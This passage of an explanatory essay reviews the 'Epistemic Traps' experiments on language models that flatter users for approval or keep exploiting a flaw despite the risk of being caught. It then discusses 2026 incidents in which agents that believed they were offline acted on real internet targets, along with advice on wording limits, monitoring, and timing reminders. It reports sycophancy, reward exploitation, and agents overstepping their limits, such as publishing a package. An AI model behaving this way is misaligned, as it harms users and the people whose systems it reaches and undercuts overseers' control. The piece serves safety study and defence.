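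$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)}=45\%$$

If an agent can't believe that its risk of being caught is above 10%, its estimate will settle at 10% no matter how often it is caught. It will then expect an exploit to earn 80 points on average, so it will never stop exploiting.

### The experiments in "Epistemic Traps"

Xu and colleagues tested both examples with six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without training them. Each run had 50 steps, and before each step the model read a record of its last ten actions and their scores.

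In the approval experiment, the models chose whether to agree with the user or correct them, and the experimenters varied how often each choice earned approval. The results broadly followed the theory. Models mostly corrected the user when only corrections earned approval more than half of the time, and mostly agreed when only agreement did. When both approval rates were high, the outcome varied a great deal between runs. When both were low, the models kept switching between agreeing and correcting.

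A much simpler rule could produce a similar pattern without any mistaken theory of users. A model that repeats an action after approval and changes it after disapproval would also favour the action with the higher approval rate, switch often when both rates are low, and seldom switch when both are high. The experimenters recorded how often the models agreed and how often they switched, but these measures don't show whether a model believed the two approval rates were linked. They could have checked by asking the model to estimate each rate, or by showing it many results for both actions and seeing whether it still chose the worse one.

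The paper overstates these results by presenting them as definitively ruling out standard equilibrium models, which assume correct beliefs. A learner who has seen only ten outcomes would often choose wrongly, even with a perfectly suitable set of beliefs.

The deception experiment gives even weaker support for the paper's main claim, because the experimenters set the models' beliefs in the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that it put the risk of being caught below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept exploiting the flaw almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. The pessimistic agent, told that the risk was above 90%, almost never tried, even when there was no risk. This is good evidence that the models followed instructions about what to believe, but it doesn't show that a belief learned in training would persist after the same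 failures.

The prompts also changed the agents' roles and priorities, not just their beliefs. One agent was a hacker, while the other was a cautious researcher whose highest priority was safety. The researcher could have held back because of this priority rather than its estimate of the risk. A better test would give all the agents the same role and goal and vary only the risk estimate, without telling any of them to ignore evidence.

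The mathematics doesn't depend on these experiments, and it shows a real danger for agents that keep learning. It's less clear how often language models face this danger, because a large model can describe an enormous range of possibilities in words. Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot form optimistic beliefs about dangerous actions. This would prevent some harm, but such an agent would never learn that an action had become safe. That may be acceptable for a few irreversible actions, and requiring the agent to check with a person has a similar effect without giving it a false belief.

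### Facts, instructions and reminders

The models in the 2026 intrusions were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which could have created a trap of this kind. If an agent treats such a statement as certain, it assigns zero odds to a real internet connection, and multiplying zero by any evidence still gives zero. Its best remaining explanation for genuine certificates and working payment sites is then a very elaborate replica. This describes the models only loosely, since Claude Mythos 5 put the chance of a real target at 5% when asked.

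Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If someone has left a connection open by mistake, an agent told that it has no internet access holds a false belief, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies. Every prompt should also name the permitted targets and actions.

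Anthropic also asks testers to monitor runs continuously and to give the monitor its own description of what the exercise allows. That description is important because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's false belief.

A correct instruction can still lose its influence during a long task. In Anthropic's replays with Mythos 5, the model never stopped without a reminder of the task's limits. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

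The reminder was just as true and just as easy to understand three turns later. Anthropic suspects the model kept going largely because it was already acting that way. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. Operators who want a correction to work should therefore have their software insert it immediately before each risky action. The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, so a reminder at the start would have been far back in the record, or missing from it, when the model published its package.
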